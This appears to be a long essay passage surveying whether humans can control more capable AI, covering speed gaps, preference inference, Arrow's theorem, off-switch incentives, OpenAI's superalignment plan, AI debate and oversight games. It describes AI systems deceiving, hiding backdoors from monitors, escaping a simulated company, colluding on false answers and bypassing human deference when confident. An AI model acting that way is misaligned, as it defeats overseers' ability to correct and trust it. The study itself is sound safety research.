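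Chin and colleagues report that an AI assistant at the payments company Klarna handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, nearly one a second, and that Klarna said it did the work of 700 people. Spending one minute checking each conversation would have required about 240 full-time workers. Klarna could therefore have checked every conversation, but this would have used up about a third of the labour the assistant saved.

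Klarna had difficulty with the variety of cases as well as with speed. The assistant handled routine questions in under two minutes, compared with eleven for a person, but service became much worse in unusual cases. The chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far, and the company began rehiring people.

Having enough time doesn't guarantee good supervision either. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had reportedly suggested. According to Chin and colleagues, seven people took part in a four-stage approval, and some signed without opening the attachments. Somebody reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval. After a public outcry, the company's chief executive lost the job. A faster channel between the AI and its supervisors would not have prevented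 the advertisement.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds that a continually learning AI may change faster than managers can follow with daily reviews. The tools people add to control it can also make the whole system harder to understand, which the paper calls a "control paradox".

### The slow chief executive

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that people could not meaningfully control a superintelligence. Aguirre defines meaningful control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

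Aguirre compares people to a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, or ten working weeks. The employees mean well, but they cannot wait weeks for every answer, so they work around the executive and gradually take over the decisions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, retells the story in the newsletter *Import AI 435* (2025) and finds it "quite persuasive".

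A large speed gap makes control difficult even without bad intentions. In a 2025 interview on the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, Aguirre imagines a worker who thinks a thousand times as fast as the boss and has orders to invent a fusion reactor. The worker wants to know whether the reactor should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, but asking means a long wait, so the worker guesses. Aguirre thinks people could no more control a superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors, so they would survive only if it were aligned with them.

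This is a strong argument against the idea that people could understand and approve every decision, but a weaker one against limits and emergency stops. If the company's bank refuses every payment above a million dollars without the executive's signature, the company has to wait, however fast it is. When the executive thinks for an hour, the company waits the equivalent of 50 hours. The executive keeps control of large payments, but the company becomes slower.

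Aguirre replies that competition would push companies to give up such delays, and that a superintelligence would outwit the people who impose them. Laws could change the competitive incentives. The second objection is harder to answer, but it depends on what the AI can reach. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reports simulations in which compulsory approvals disproportionately reduced the advantage of the most intelligent agents. For example, if a project takes one agent 100 days and another one day, adding a ten-day approval process for both cuts the faster agent's lead from hundredfold to tenfold. This works only if the agent cannot get what it wants through purely digital steps that nobody has to approve.

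Aguirre also concedes that a technical path to controlled superintelligence "might theoretically exist", in which developers build formally verified systems and slowly expand what those systems can do. So although *Control Inversion* calls superintelligence "fundamentally uncontrollable", its case is strongest as a prediction about what will happen if developers continue as they are.

### When errors outrun correction

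Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make the more radical claim that control would fail in the long run even if the AI tried to keep people safe. They consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that no longer needs people, because its machinery maintains and replaces its own parts. These parts constantly affect each other and their surroundings. To correct a harmful effect, the AGI has to detect it, work out its consequences and act. It can do this for only a small share of the effects.

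Some parts have uncorrected effects that happen to help those parts last longer or multiply. Those effects become more common, as useful mutations do in evolution. Machines need different conditions from people, so Landry and Ellen expect the environment to become one in which people cannot live. A more powerful AGI would not solve the problem, because it would also have more parts whose effects need correction.

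In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen outlines how this could become an impossibility theorem, but says the purpose of a research field is to check the premises and the formal reasoning. In the comments on the 2023 essay *The Control Problem*, one reader objected that a powerful aligned AGI would decide what happens on Earth instead of leaving it to selection. Ellen answered that carrying out those decisions also requires feedback loops, which have the same limits. Another commenter doubted that machines would have to displace living things, since the machines could leave Earth or live in symbiosis with them.

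The weak point in Landry and Ellen's argument is the step from most effects going uncorrected to harmful effects prevailing. Nobody monitors most of a refrigerator's effects either, but nearly all of them die out. By the data-rate theorem, a controller can ignore any number of deviations that shrink by themselves. Landry and Ellen would have to show that some harmful effect will always grow faster than the AGI can correct it.

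Selection also requires variation that persists. Computers can attach a 256-bit checksum to each copy of a program, so random damage has only about a 1 in 10^77 chance of going unnoticed, and selection can act on almost no copying errors. Checksums don't prevent changes in worn hardware or in what the AGI learns, so Landry and Ellen's scenario remains possible, but they have not proved it inevitable.

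### Does the supervisor have to keep up?

One reply to these arguments is that a controller needs different responses only for differences in the AI's behaviour that affect the protected outcome. For example, an AI may be able to write more messages than anyone could ever read, but if people only want to keep a safe closed and no message can open it, the messages don't matter. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that people should ask whether they can still secure what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, and not only whether they control the AI.

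The reply is less helpful when the outcome people want to protect is broad. If they want an AI never to mislead anyone, almost every sentence it writes can matter. They could respond to every problem by switching the AI off, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that an organisation may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to keep essential services running afterwards.

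Another reply is that errors may not grow even if nobody corrects them. The controller of a stable system needs little information, and so does the controller of an unstable one if errors grow slowly. If they grow by 1% at each step, the formula gives a minimum of log₂ 1.01, or about 0.014 bits per step. By that formula, a person who supplied 10 bits a second could control the system at almost 700 steps a second, compared with fewer than five if errors quadrupled at each step.

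Engineers can build in some of this stability. Suppose an AI agent's permission to spend money expires every evening unless a person renews it. If the supervisor falls behind, the agent stops spending, so inattention causes delay instead of growing losses. But the agent can still do a lot of damage before the evening. An AI that copies itself to other computers would be especially unstable, because each copy could make more copies. The expiry date would help only if those computers enforced it.

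People can also delegate, so a slow supervisor does not have to close every feedback loop personally. *Diversity enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (2019) describes how this works in the eye. When someone rides a bicycle down a bumpy trail while watching a moving target, the visual cortex follows the target with a delay of about 100 milliseconds. That is too slow to compensate for the bumps, so circuits in the brainstem do this within milliseconds, and the cortex only has to keep the eye on the right target.

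For an AI agent, the fast layer could be a spending limit or an automatic monitor that passes unusual cases to a person. Delegation doesn't reduce the total information the data-rate theorem requires, but most of it no longer has to pass through a human at 10 bits a second.

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy predicts that if people and AI share control, the human brain will eventually stop playing a part, because it will be too slow and have nothing of value to offer. Eye movement is a counterexample to the claim about speed, since the cortex still chooses the target even though it is slower than the circuits that move the eye. People could likewise keep choosing what an AI should achieve, if they can still enforce the choice. But the fast, automatic layer of control has to be right about whatever it decides without them. This is easy for a spending limit, whereas a monitor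 that has to recognise a deceptive email may need to be almost as capable as the AI that wrote it.

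## Can more data and computing power settle what people want an AI to do?

Even if people can enforce their chosen goals on a fast AI, the AI first has to learn what those goals are. People could write them down, but a written goal usually leaves something out, and proving that the AI meets the written goal does not add what is missing. Some researchers therefore want AI to infer people's goals from their behavior, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning.

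### Goals and mistakes

Suppose Maria can buy the same train ticket for £20 or £30, and she pays £20. An AI could explain this in at least three ways:

| What Maria wants | How she chooses | What an AI should do for her |
|---|---|---|
| To keep her money | She picks whatever serves her goal best | Look for cheaper tickets |
| To lose her money | She picks whatever serves her goal worst | Look for dearer tickets |
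| Nothing in particular | She buys the cheaper ticket out of habit | Anything, since she doesn't mind |

If she buys the cheapest ticket a thousand more times, all three explanations still fit.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the scores and produces that behaviour.

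More data does not help, because the theorem already assumes that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation. More computing power doesn't help either, because the AI could predict Maria perfectly and still not know whether to save her money or waste it. Asking her would not settle this, because her answer is behaviour too. If she always did what served her goal worst, she would ask for cheap tickets while wanting expensive ones.

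Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation. Adding two minus signs, one in front of the scores and one in front of the planner, turns a program for the first explanation of Maria's choice into a program for the second. The two programs are therefore almost the same length in any language where a minus sign takes little code.

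The simplest explanations, such as that Maria wants to do exactly what she does, may be even less useful. A realistic explanation also has to describe her mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the realistic explanation longer, but they present this as a conjecture.

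The AI cannot avoid this risk by acting cautiously either. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that whatever the AI does, its loss will be at least half the maximum possible under some goal it cannot rule out. For example, if Maria might want either ticket and the AI tosses a coin to choose, it has a 50% chance of buying the wrong one, whichever she wants.

### What people assume about each other

Yet no ticket clerk would think that Maria wants to lose her money. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and that these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. One such assumption might be that someone who swears after missing a train wanted to catch it. Once an AI has such assumptions, more data can again help it learn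 what people want, such as how much Maria would pay to arrive an hour earlier.

Language models pick up many of these assumptions from human writing, which is full of excuses, complaints, apologies and gossip about other people's motives. This doesn't refute the theorem, because writing is behaviour too, and a model trained to predict it learns what people say about their wants. Developers add another assumption when they train the model to treat those statements as a guide to what it should do. For train tickets, hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, so the limit in principle has little practical effect.

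Where people's judgements differ, more text would give an AI a better record of the disagreement but would not settle which side it should take. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Other studies found that people disagree about which choice is rational in certain gambles, that some change their minds after hearing an argument, and that the order of questions affects what people say about their own values. An AI could also know what people want without pursuing it, just as a con artist may understand a victim's wishes very well.

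### Can a rulebook define harm?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can completely capture a concept such as harm. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, states the result as an inequality:

I(O;I) < H(O)

O is the correct classification of each situation as harmful or harmless, and H(O) is its entropy. I is the specification, and I(O;I) is the number of bits it supplies about the correct classification. If half of all situations are harmful, H(O) is one bit. A specification that misjudges one in ten harmful situations and one in ten harmless ones supplies about 0.53 bits. According to the inequality I(O;I) < H(O), every specification supplies less than the full bit.

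Young assumes that H(O) is above zero and that harm is external to the specification, meaning that people and circumstances determine what counts as harm. From this externality, Young infers that harm must contain information the specification lacks, but that doesn't follow. Whether a whole number is odd is also a fact outside any rulebook, and for random numbers its entropy is one bit. Yet a rule that uses only the last digit captures the whole bit. Information theory shows only that I(O;I) cannot exceed H(O). To prove that it is always smaller, Young has to assume that every specification leaves something out, which is what the theorem was supposed to show.

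Young's examples are more convincing than the proof. Chemotherapy may help a patient who can recover and harm one who is dying and wants comfort. An AI that decides whom a hospital treats first may have to choose between five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Minimising the total harm favours the five, while minimising the worst harm favours the one. If doctors are evenly split between these two meanings of "minimising harm", no rule can agree with all of them, and more data would only confirm the split. But the hospital can choose one meaning and write a rule for it, which requires a decision rather than more information. Young's stronger claims are conjectures, including the claim that no system can guarantee alignment with an ambiguous concept.

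Dalrymple and colleagues formally define an event as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a painkiller that removes half the pain, although a better drug is available. The doctor has done no harm if the default is no treatment, but has done harm if the default is the usual standard of care. The definition is finite and precise, but somebody has to choose the default, and people may disagree about it.

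Young also proposes I(O;I)/H(O) as a measure of how well an AI is aligned. However, a rulebook that called every harmful act harmless and every harmless act harmful would get a perfect score of 1, because anyone who knew it was reversed could recover the correct answers. Like the attempt to infer Maria's goal, the measure can't distinguish the right answer from its opposite.

Young proposes physical limits on what an AI can do, such as caps on a robot's speed, force and reach. A circuit breaker trips at a certain current, whatever the software does. Such limits avoid the need to define harm, but they do little about chatbots, whose messages can hurt people without physical force.

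### The cost of agreeing on many goals

People who can describe their goals still have to bring an AI, and each other, to the same understanding of them. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much they would have to communicate. The model has M objectives, such as honesty and privacy, and N agents, who may be people or AIs and who start with different beliefs. They exchange messages until any two agents' expected scores for each objective almost certainly differ by no more than a small amount ε. In the worst case, the number of bits they need grows at least in proportion to

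M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the minimum number of bits the agents exchange, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. This minimum holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, because it measures how much they have to tell each other.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable", but the bound doesn't show this for ordinary numbers. If the constant factor is one, a million objectives, a thousand agents and an ε of one in a thousand require about 10^13 bits, which a connection carrying a billion bits a second could send in less than three hours. If every bit had to come from people, a thousand of them, each supplying 10 bits a second without sleep, would need more than 30 years.

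Learning what people want would take an unattainable amount of data and computing power if they had an enormous number of separate objectives, for example if they wanted something unrelated in each of 2^100 possible situations. Human wishes are probably more regular than that. Someone who doesn't want an AI to steal a red bicycle doesn't need to say so again about a blue one.

Nayebi also proves a higher bound for a class of methods in which each bit changes the agents' beliefs only by a limited factor. For these methods, the number of bits needed also grows with the number of possible situations, which doubles with every additional yes-or-no fact. Agents with limited computing power who learn by sampling may also need an enormous number of samples to come across a rare disaster. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that people did not want, is inevitable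 somewhere in a large enough world.

But agreement is still possible. Nayebi gives methods for reaching it that require manageable resources when there are few objectives and situations. He proposes agreeing on a short list of values and concentrating testing where mistakes would do the most damage.

### When people want different things

A short list may still leave people in conflict. Imagine three residents who ask an AI to rank repairs to their building:

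| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Roof | Lift | Garden |
| Ben | Lift | Garden | Roof |
| Clara | Garden | Roof | Lift |

Two of the three people prefer the roof to the lift, two prefer the lift to the garden, and two prefer the garden to the roof. Majority voting therefore cannot rank the options, because each one loses to another.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has some such defect if there are at least three options. He showed that no method can meet all of these conditions:

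- It produces a consistent ranking, without circles, whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

For example, the AI could give each option two points for a first place and one for a second place. Suppose that in a building with five residents, three rank the roof first, the lift second and the garden third, while two rank the lift first, the garden second and the roof third. The lift beats the roof by seven points to six. If those two residents move the roof ahead of the garden, the roof beats the lift by eight points to seven. Nobody has changed their mind about whether the roof is better than the lift, so this method breaks the third condition.

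No computer can find a method that meets all of Arrow's conditions, because the theorem covers every possible method. But people can change the task. If they have only two options, majority voting meets every condition. Majority voting also works for choosing a room's temperature if an odd number of people vote and each prefers settings closer to their own favourite, because the middle favourite then beats every other setting.

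The AI could also take account of how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that conflicting values are "far from impossible to handle". He mentions an AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, which are numbers for how good an outcome is for each person. To add them up, the AI needs a common scale, which it can't learn from people's behaviour. If it multiplies all of Anna's utilities by ten, it still predicts the same choices by Anna, but she now counts as much as ten people in the sum. Someone has to decide that each resident counts equally, and what counting equally means.

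### Advice that anyone can use

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a colleague may try to make her unhappy, and asks what tactics to expect. A list would help her prepare, but someone planning to torment a colleague could ask the same question. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest such tactics to a user who admitted wanting to hurt a colleague, but gave examples to one who claimed to be the likely victim.

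They then asked whether a clever enough AI could find an answer that helps only the honest user. In their model a defender and an attacker compete, and whatever one gains the other loses. The attacker can calculate anything the defender can. Mattsson and colleagues prove that an AI cannot meet these three conditions together:

- It always tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy.
- In at least one contest, the attacker doesn't learn enough to work out his.
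- Both receive the same advice, because the AI cannot tell them apart.

The reason is that a best strategy can be hard to find from scratch, but an attacker who knows the defender's strategy can easily calculate his own. In one example, the defender divides guards of different strengths between two doors, and the attacker is as strong as half the guards together. If the attacker and the guards he faces are equally strong, a coin toss decides who wins at the left door, while the defender wins at the right door. When some division of the guards makes the two doors equally strong, the attacker should choose the left door two times out of three. When no division does, he should choose each door half the time. With many guards, finding out which case applies may be intractable, but good advice to the defender reveals which one does.

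The theorem measures harm by whether the attacker can find his best strategy, not by how much damage he does. In these contests, a defender who plays her best strategy is guaranteed a certain average result, however much the attacker knows. Public advice can therefore still leave her better off than before. Such advice is worse for people who never asked for it, such as a colleague who doesn't know that somebody is planning to torment her.

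The AI can sometimes help the defender by withholding information when only the attacker could use it. Mattsson and colleagues describe a contest with four equally likely situations. In two of them, only the defender can use the information, and in the other two only the attacker can. If the AI reveals everything or nothing, the defender wins half the time on average. If it reveals the information only in the two situations where she can use it, she wins three quarters of the time.

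But silence can also reveal information. In another example, an attacker who doesn't know whether a defender is weak or strong makes only a minor attack. If he knows that an AI would announce her strength, he takes its silence as a sign of weakness and makes a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, even though the AI is on her side.

Developers could get around the theorem by vetting users or having the AI ask questions that a real victim could answer more easily than an attacker could. Either method gives the AI information about who is asking, which faster computers cannot supply. But attackers can lie, so the result depends on what the AI can verify and how much effort it takes to pose as a victim.

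### Machines that are unsure what people want

In October 2026, after OpenAI dropped a model that had shown deceptive behaviour in tests, Russell said in an interview that perfect alignment with human goals is unattainable. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports that he regrets introducing the term "alignment" for this purpose in 2014. His example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and whose food and family then turned to gold too. Russell thinks a fixed goal works for a machine in a laboratory, where people can foresee most of the consequences, but fails for a powerful AI in the real world.

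Russell has long argued for a different way to design AI, although the headline of the interview, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, could suggest that he has given up on controlling it. He proposes machines that are uncertain about the true objective, which he expects to make them more controllable and deferential. In the version that Quanta Magazine (2020) reports, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out unsure what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. Russell also wants governments to certify AI models before release, as they do with passenger aircraft.

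Uncertainty about what people want can give an AI a reason to accept an off switch. Suppose an AI estimates a 60% chance that Maria will like its plan, which is worth 10 to her if she likes it and −10 if she doesn't. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI lets Maria switch it off when she dislikes the plan, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. An AI designed to satisfy Maria's preferences therefore has a reason to keep the switch working.

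This reason depends on Maria using the switch well. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, letting her decide is worth 6 − 10e, so the AI would do better to go ahead if she were wrong more than 40% of the time. If it were 99% sure that she would like the plan, it would do better to go ahead if she were wrong more than 1% of the time. So the more an AI learns about people, the less reason it has to defer to them. That is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but dangerous if it started from a wrong assumption about how people choose.

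If the AI thinks that Maria is as likely to press the switch for a good plan as for a bad one, it learns nothing from her decision. Letting her decide is then worth only 1, and the AI will go ahead without her. Russell's design therefore needs a built-in assumption that people usually know when to say no. This assumption is much smaller than a complete list of human values, but, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, data about behaviour alone cannot supply it.

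### Is it enough if people can correct the system?

An AI that people can reliably stop and change may not need to share their values. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". A rule such as "stop when someone presses the red button" is short, and nobody has to infer it from behaviour. It adds only one objective to Nayebi's list. Arrow's theorem does not apply, because the question of whether to stop has only two answers.

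Nayebi has followed up the agreement bounds with a design for such a system. It has five objectives in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. The AI may never sacrifice a higher objective for a lower one. An AI that is never completely sure it has met the first objective might therefore work on it forever and never start the task. To prevent this, Nayebi makes the higher objectives simple tests of the next step, such as whether a person has approved it.

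But correction brings back some of the old problems. The AI must not manipulate people into leaving the button alone, so someone has to define manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they choose badly by their own goals. To apply this definition, the AI has to know those goals. A designer could instead forbid the AI to discuss the button, which is easier to check but would also stop it from warning people that they are about to press it by mistake.

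Making an AI correctable also doesn't settle who may give it orders. A perfectly correctable AI would obey an attacker who took over its controls just as readily as it would obey its owner. And once people have stopped the AI, they have to decide what to change. They usually have more than two options, so Arrow's theorem applies again, but they can take their time deciding while the AI is off.

People also have to notice that something needs correcting. Maria would object to a train ticket for £300, but she might sign a contract her AI had drafted without seeing the clause that will make her lose her house.

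## Can AI be used to keep more capable AI under control?

Maria could ask a second AI to read the contract before she signs it. If it points out the clause about her house, she needs no legal training to object. A company could have AIs check everything its other AIs produce, as long as it had enough computers to run them.

The prospect of using AI to control more capable AI is the strongest reason to treat control as a matter of engineering. A millionfold increase in computer speed lets an exhaustive search cover only about 20 more on-off inputs, but it lets AI models do a million times as much reading, programming and research. The essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimated all the work on AI safety so far at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. Ten thousand AI researchers, each as productive as a person, would add 10,000 person-years every year.

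The same essay warned that the hardest problems need a new idea, which money cannot simply buy. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakens that objection, because Anthropic can run many copies of the AI that helped find it.

### OpenAI's plan of 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI built a research programme on this idea. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it promised to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence within four years, using 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The new team would first build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

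The team also had to ensure that the first automated researcher was itself aligned. The team planned to have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, and to automate the search for bad behaviour. It also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods would detect them.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the group of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything close to the promised share. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year.

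OpenAI therefore never put the plan to a real test. The episode is evidence about how a company divides its computing power between safety and products, but it is little evidence about whether AI labour can solve the problem. Still, more computing power removes an engineering limit only if somebody uses it to work on that limit.

### Leike's argument

Leike went on to work at Anthropic and returned to the idea in January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*. The argument has four steps:

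1. A superintelligence may be extremely hard to align, because people would not understand much of what it did.
2. People do not have to align it themselves. They only need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do this research well.
3. They can check such an AI, because it works at their own level in the field they know best.
4. If people could work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI of equal ability can work it out too, and can then take over the job of aligning its successors.

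Leike thinks this AI researcher is close to being built. By the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams said they would rather give up 10–25% of their staff than lose their AI tools.

He also acknowledges that his team spent a good part of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", whose answers nobody can mark as right or wrong, and made little progress. Deciding which experiment is worth doing is one such task. Leike replies that much alignment research can be scored. For example, a weak model might answer 60% of some questions correctly, while a strong model reaches 80% if it trains on the correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% after training only on the weak model's answers, the weak supervisor has recovered three quarters of the gap. Automated researchers could try thousands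 of methods and keep those that raise this figure. However, researchers can calculate it only for questions whose answers they already know, and a superintelligence would mostly work on other questions.

Tests of later models support both his optimism and his worry. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But in a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks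 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Outsiders cannot easily judge how close the automated researcher is. Anthropic showed METR much internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that alignment is not yet good enough for AI to take over the work. He thinks progress requires many rounds of experiments that turn computing power into models that are more honest and follow instructions better, rather than one clever idea that an AI might supply. AI can help with these experiments, but people cannot wait for it to finish, because companies are giving AI more and more consequential work. Like Leike, Barak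 treats the problem as one of engineering, but his view is less reassuring because it makes success depend on how quickly the experiments go.

### When checking is easier than doing

Leike's third step depends on people being able to check work they did not do, and they often can. For example, people who can't do a backflip can still tell whether a robot has done one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, compare this with problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find.

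Some work is too difficult to check without help. Maria may read the contract twice and miss the clause about her house, but she recognises the problem once somebody shows it to her. A critic can therefore help her judge work she couldn't judge alone. But the critic may also be wrong, or may be trying to frighten her away from a good contract, so she needs a second critic to check the first. The second critic's reply may also be flawed, and so on.

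Checking work can be harder than doing it. A programmer can make a mistake in a second that is hard for someone else to find by reading the code. Nobody can quickly check a claim that a line of research will produce useful results in five years. Supervision by AI works best when a false claim leaves evidence that a critic can point to.

### A debate between two AIs

Irving and colleagues turned this chain of criticism into a game. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information, and each AI tries only to win.

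Suppose one AI tells Maria that the contract is safe. The other answers that clause 14 lets the lender take her house if she pays a day late. The first replies that clause 20 gives her 90 days to catch up. Maria now only has to read clause 20. The full case for or against the contract may be very long, but the debate follows only one chain of claims and replies, and each AI has a reason to steer it to the point where its opponent is weakest.

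The theorem behind the proposal replaces Maria with a simple program that must decide quickly. The program can handle the problems in NP by checking a single AI's answer. If it instead judges two AIs that debate perfectly, it can reach the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a modest amount of memory. The debate remains manageable because its length grows only as a fixed power of the question's size.

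Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 25 primes below 100, but Alice claims there are 26. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and she answers 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 upwards. Bob says the 11 is false. Alice splits that half again, and her new counts must add up to 11, so at least one of them must be false too. After a few more rounds she has to claim that a single number, such as 95, is prime. The judge finds that 95 is divisible by 5, so Alice loses. For a range of 2^80 numbers, the debate would take only about 80 rounds, and the judge would still do nothing harder than check sums and test whether one number is prime.

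The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge always gets the last, small question right. Nobody has proved a similar result for human judges, so with them the proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that only experiments can show where this is true. In their experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two AIs competed to choose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

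The debaters could show only real pixels, which made lying harder. Debate cannot settle whether a coin came down heads if nobody can show the judge the coin, however much computing power the debaters have.

### Arguments that nobody can check

Lying becomes easier if neither debater can find the lie. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 1,000-digit number is prime. Bob runs a quick test that shows it is not, but the test doesn't identify its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to factor a hard number of that size. Alice then splits her claim in two, saying that there is no factor in the lower part of the range and none in the upper part. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. If there is only one factor to find, he has to guess correctly more than 1,600 times in a row as the splitting repeats.

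Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has appeared in experiments as well as in theory. The 2018 theorem avoids it only because a Bob with unlimited computing power could find the factor.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gave one solution, a set of rules under which the honest side wins even with limited computing time. The drawback is that a debater must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which for a large program means documenting every part of it.

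*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets the debaters split claims again but changes Bob's task. He now estimates the probability that each part is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose one estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. In the example, Bob could divide the possible factors into a thousand equally likely ranges and give each a 0.1% chance of containing the factor. If Alice has no better idea where the factor is, she cannot show that any of these estimates is wrong, so she loses. Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice.

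This protects the judge against false arguments but also defeats some true ones. Suppose an honest argument has a hundred steps that must all hold. If Bob gives each step a 99% chance and treats them as independent, he gives the whole argument only a 37% chance, and Alice can hardly win by showing that a step deserved 100% instead of 99%. Such small doubts do less damage to an argument supported by many separate tests, because it can still hold when one test fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such arguments stable and prove that an honest Alice can win if she has one. Most mathematical proofs are not stable, but people can check them with a proof checker instead.

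In July 2026 they corrected an error that three of them had found in the main theorem, which had relied on a faulty definition of stability. So specialists can publish a mistaken theorem about how to supervise AI, and it took specialists to notice this one, even though this is the field where Leike expects people to check an AI's work with confidence.

The number of debaters can also matter. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies AIs that mainly want the judge to choose their answer but also slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. There are two possible answers, and the true one is slightly easier to support. If the number of AIs is even, they all tell the truth, because a tie goes to the truth and a lone liar would lose. If it is odd, no tie is possible, so their slight preference for a wrong judgment decides the outcome. They all give the same false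 answer, and the judge hears no debate. If the truth is slightly harder to support and the AIs slightly prefer the judge to be right, the pattern reverses. This is a toy model, but it shows that adding another AI does not always make supervision safer.

### Supervision across a widening gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how much weaker a supervisor can be than the AI it supervises. It uses four games in which one language model, the "Guard", tries to keep control and another, the "Houdini", tries to defeat it. The paper rates the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven.

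They then estimated how often supervision would succeed if the AI under supervision were 400 points more capable in general than the first Guard:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must work out which player is secretly their enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
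| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks better than it is, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In all four games, success generally fell as the gap grew.

The trends behind these figures are more encouraging for Debate. Stronger debaters were no better at fooling the judge, while stronger judges were right more often. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than Guards did, but mainly because weaker models often failed to produce a working fault. Working faults from more capable models were no harder to detect.

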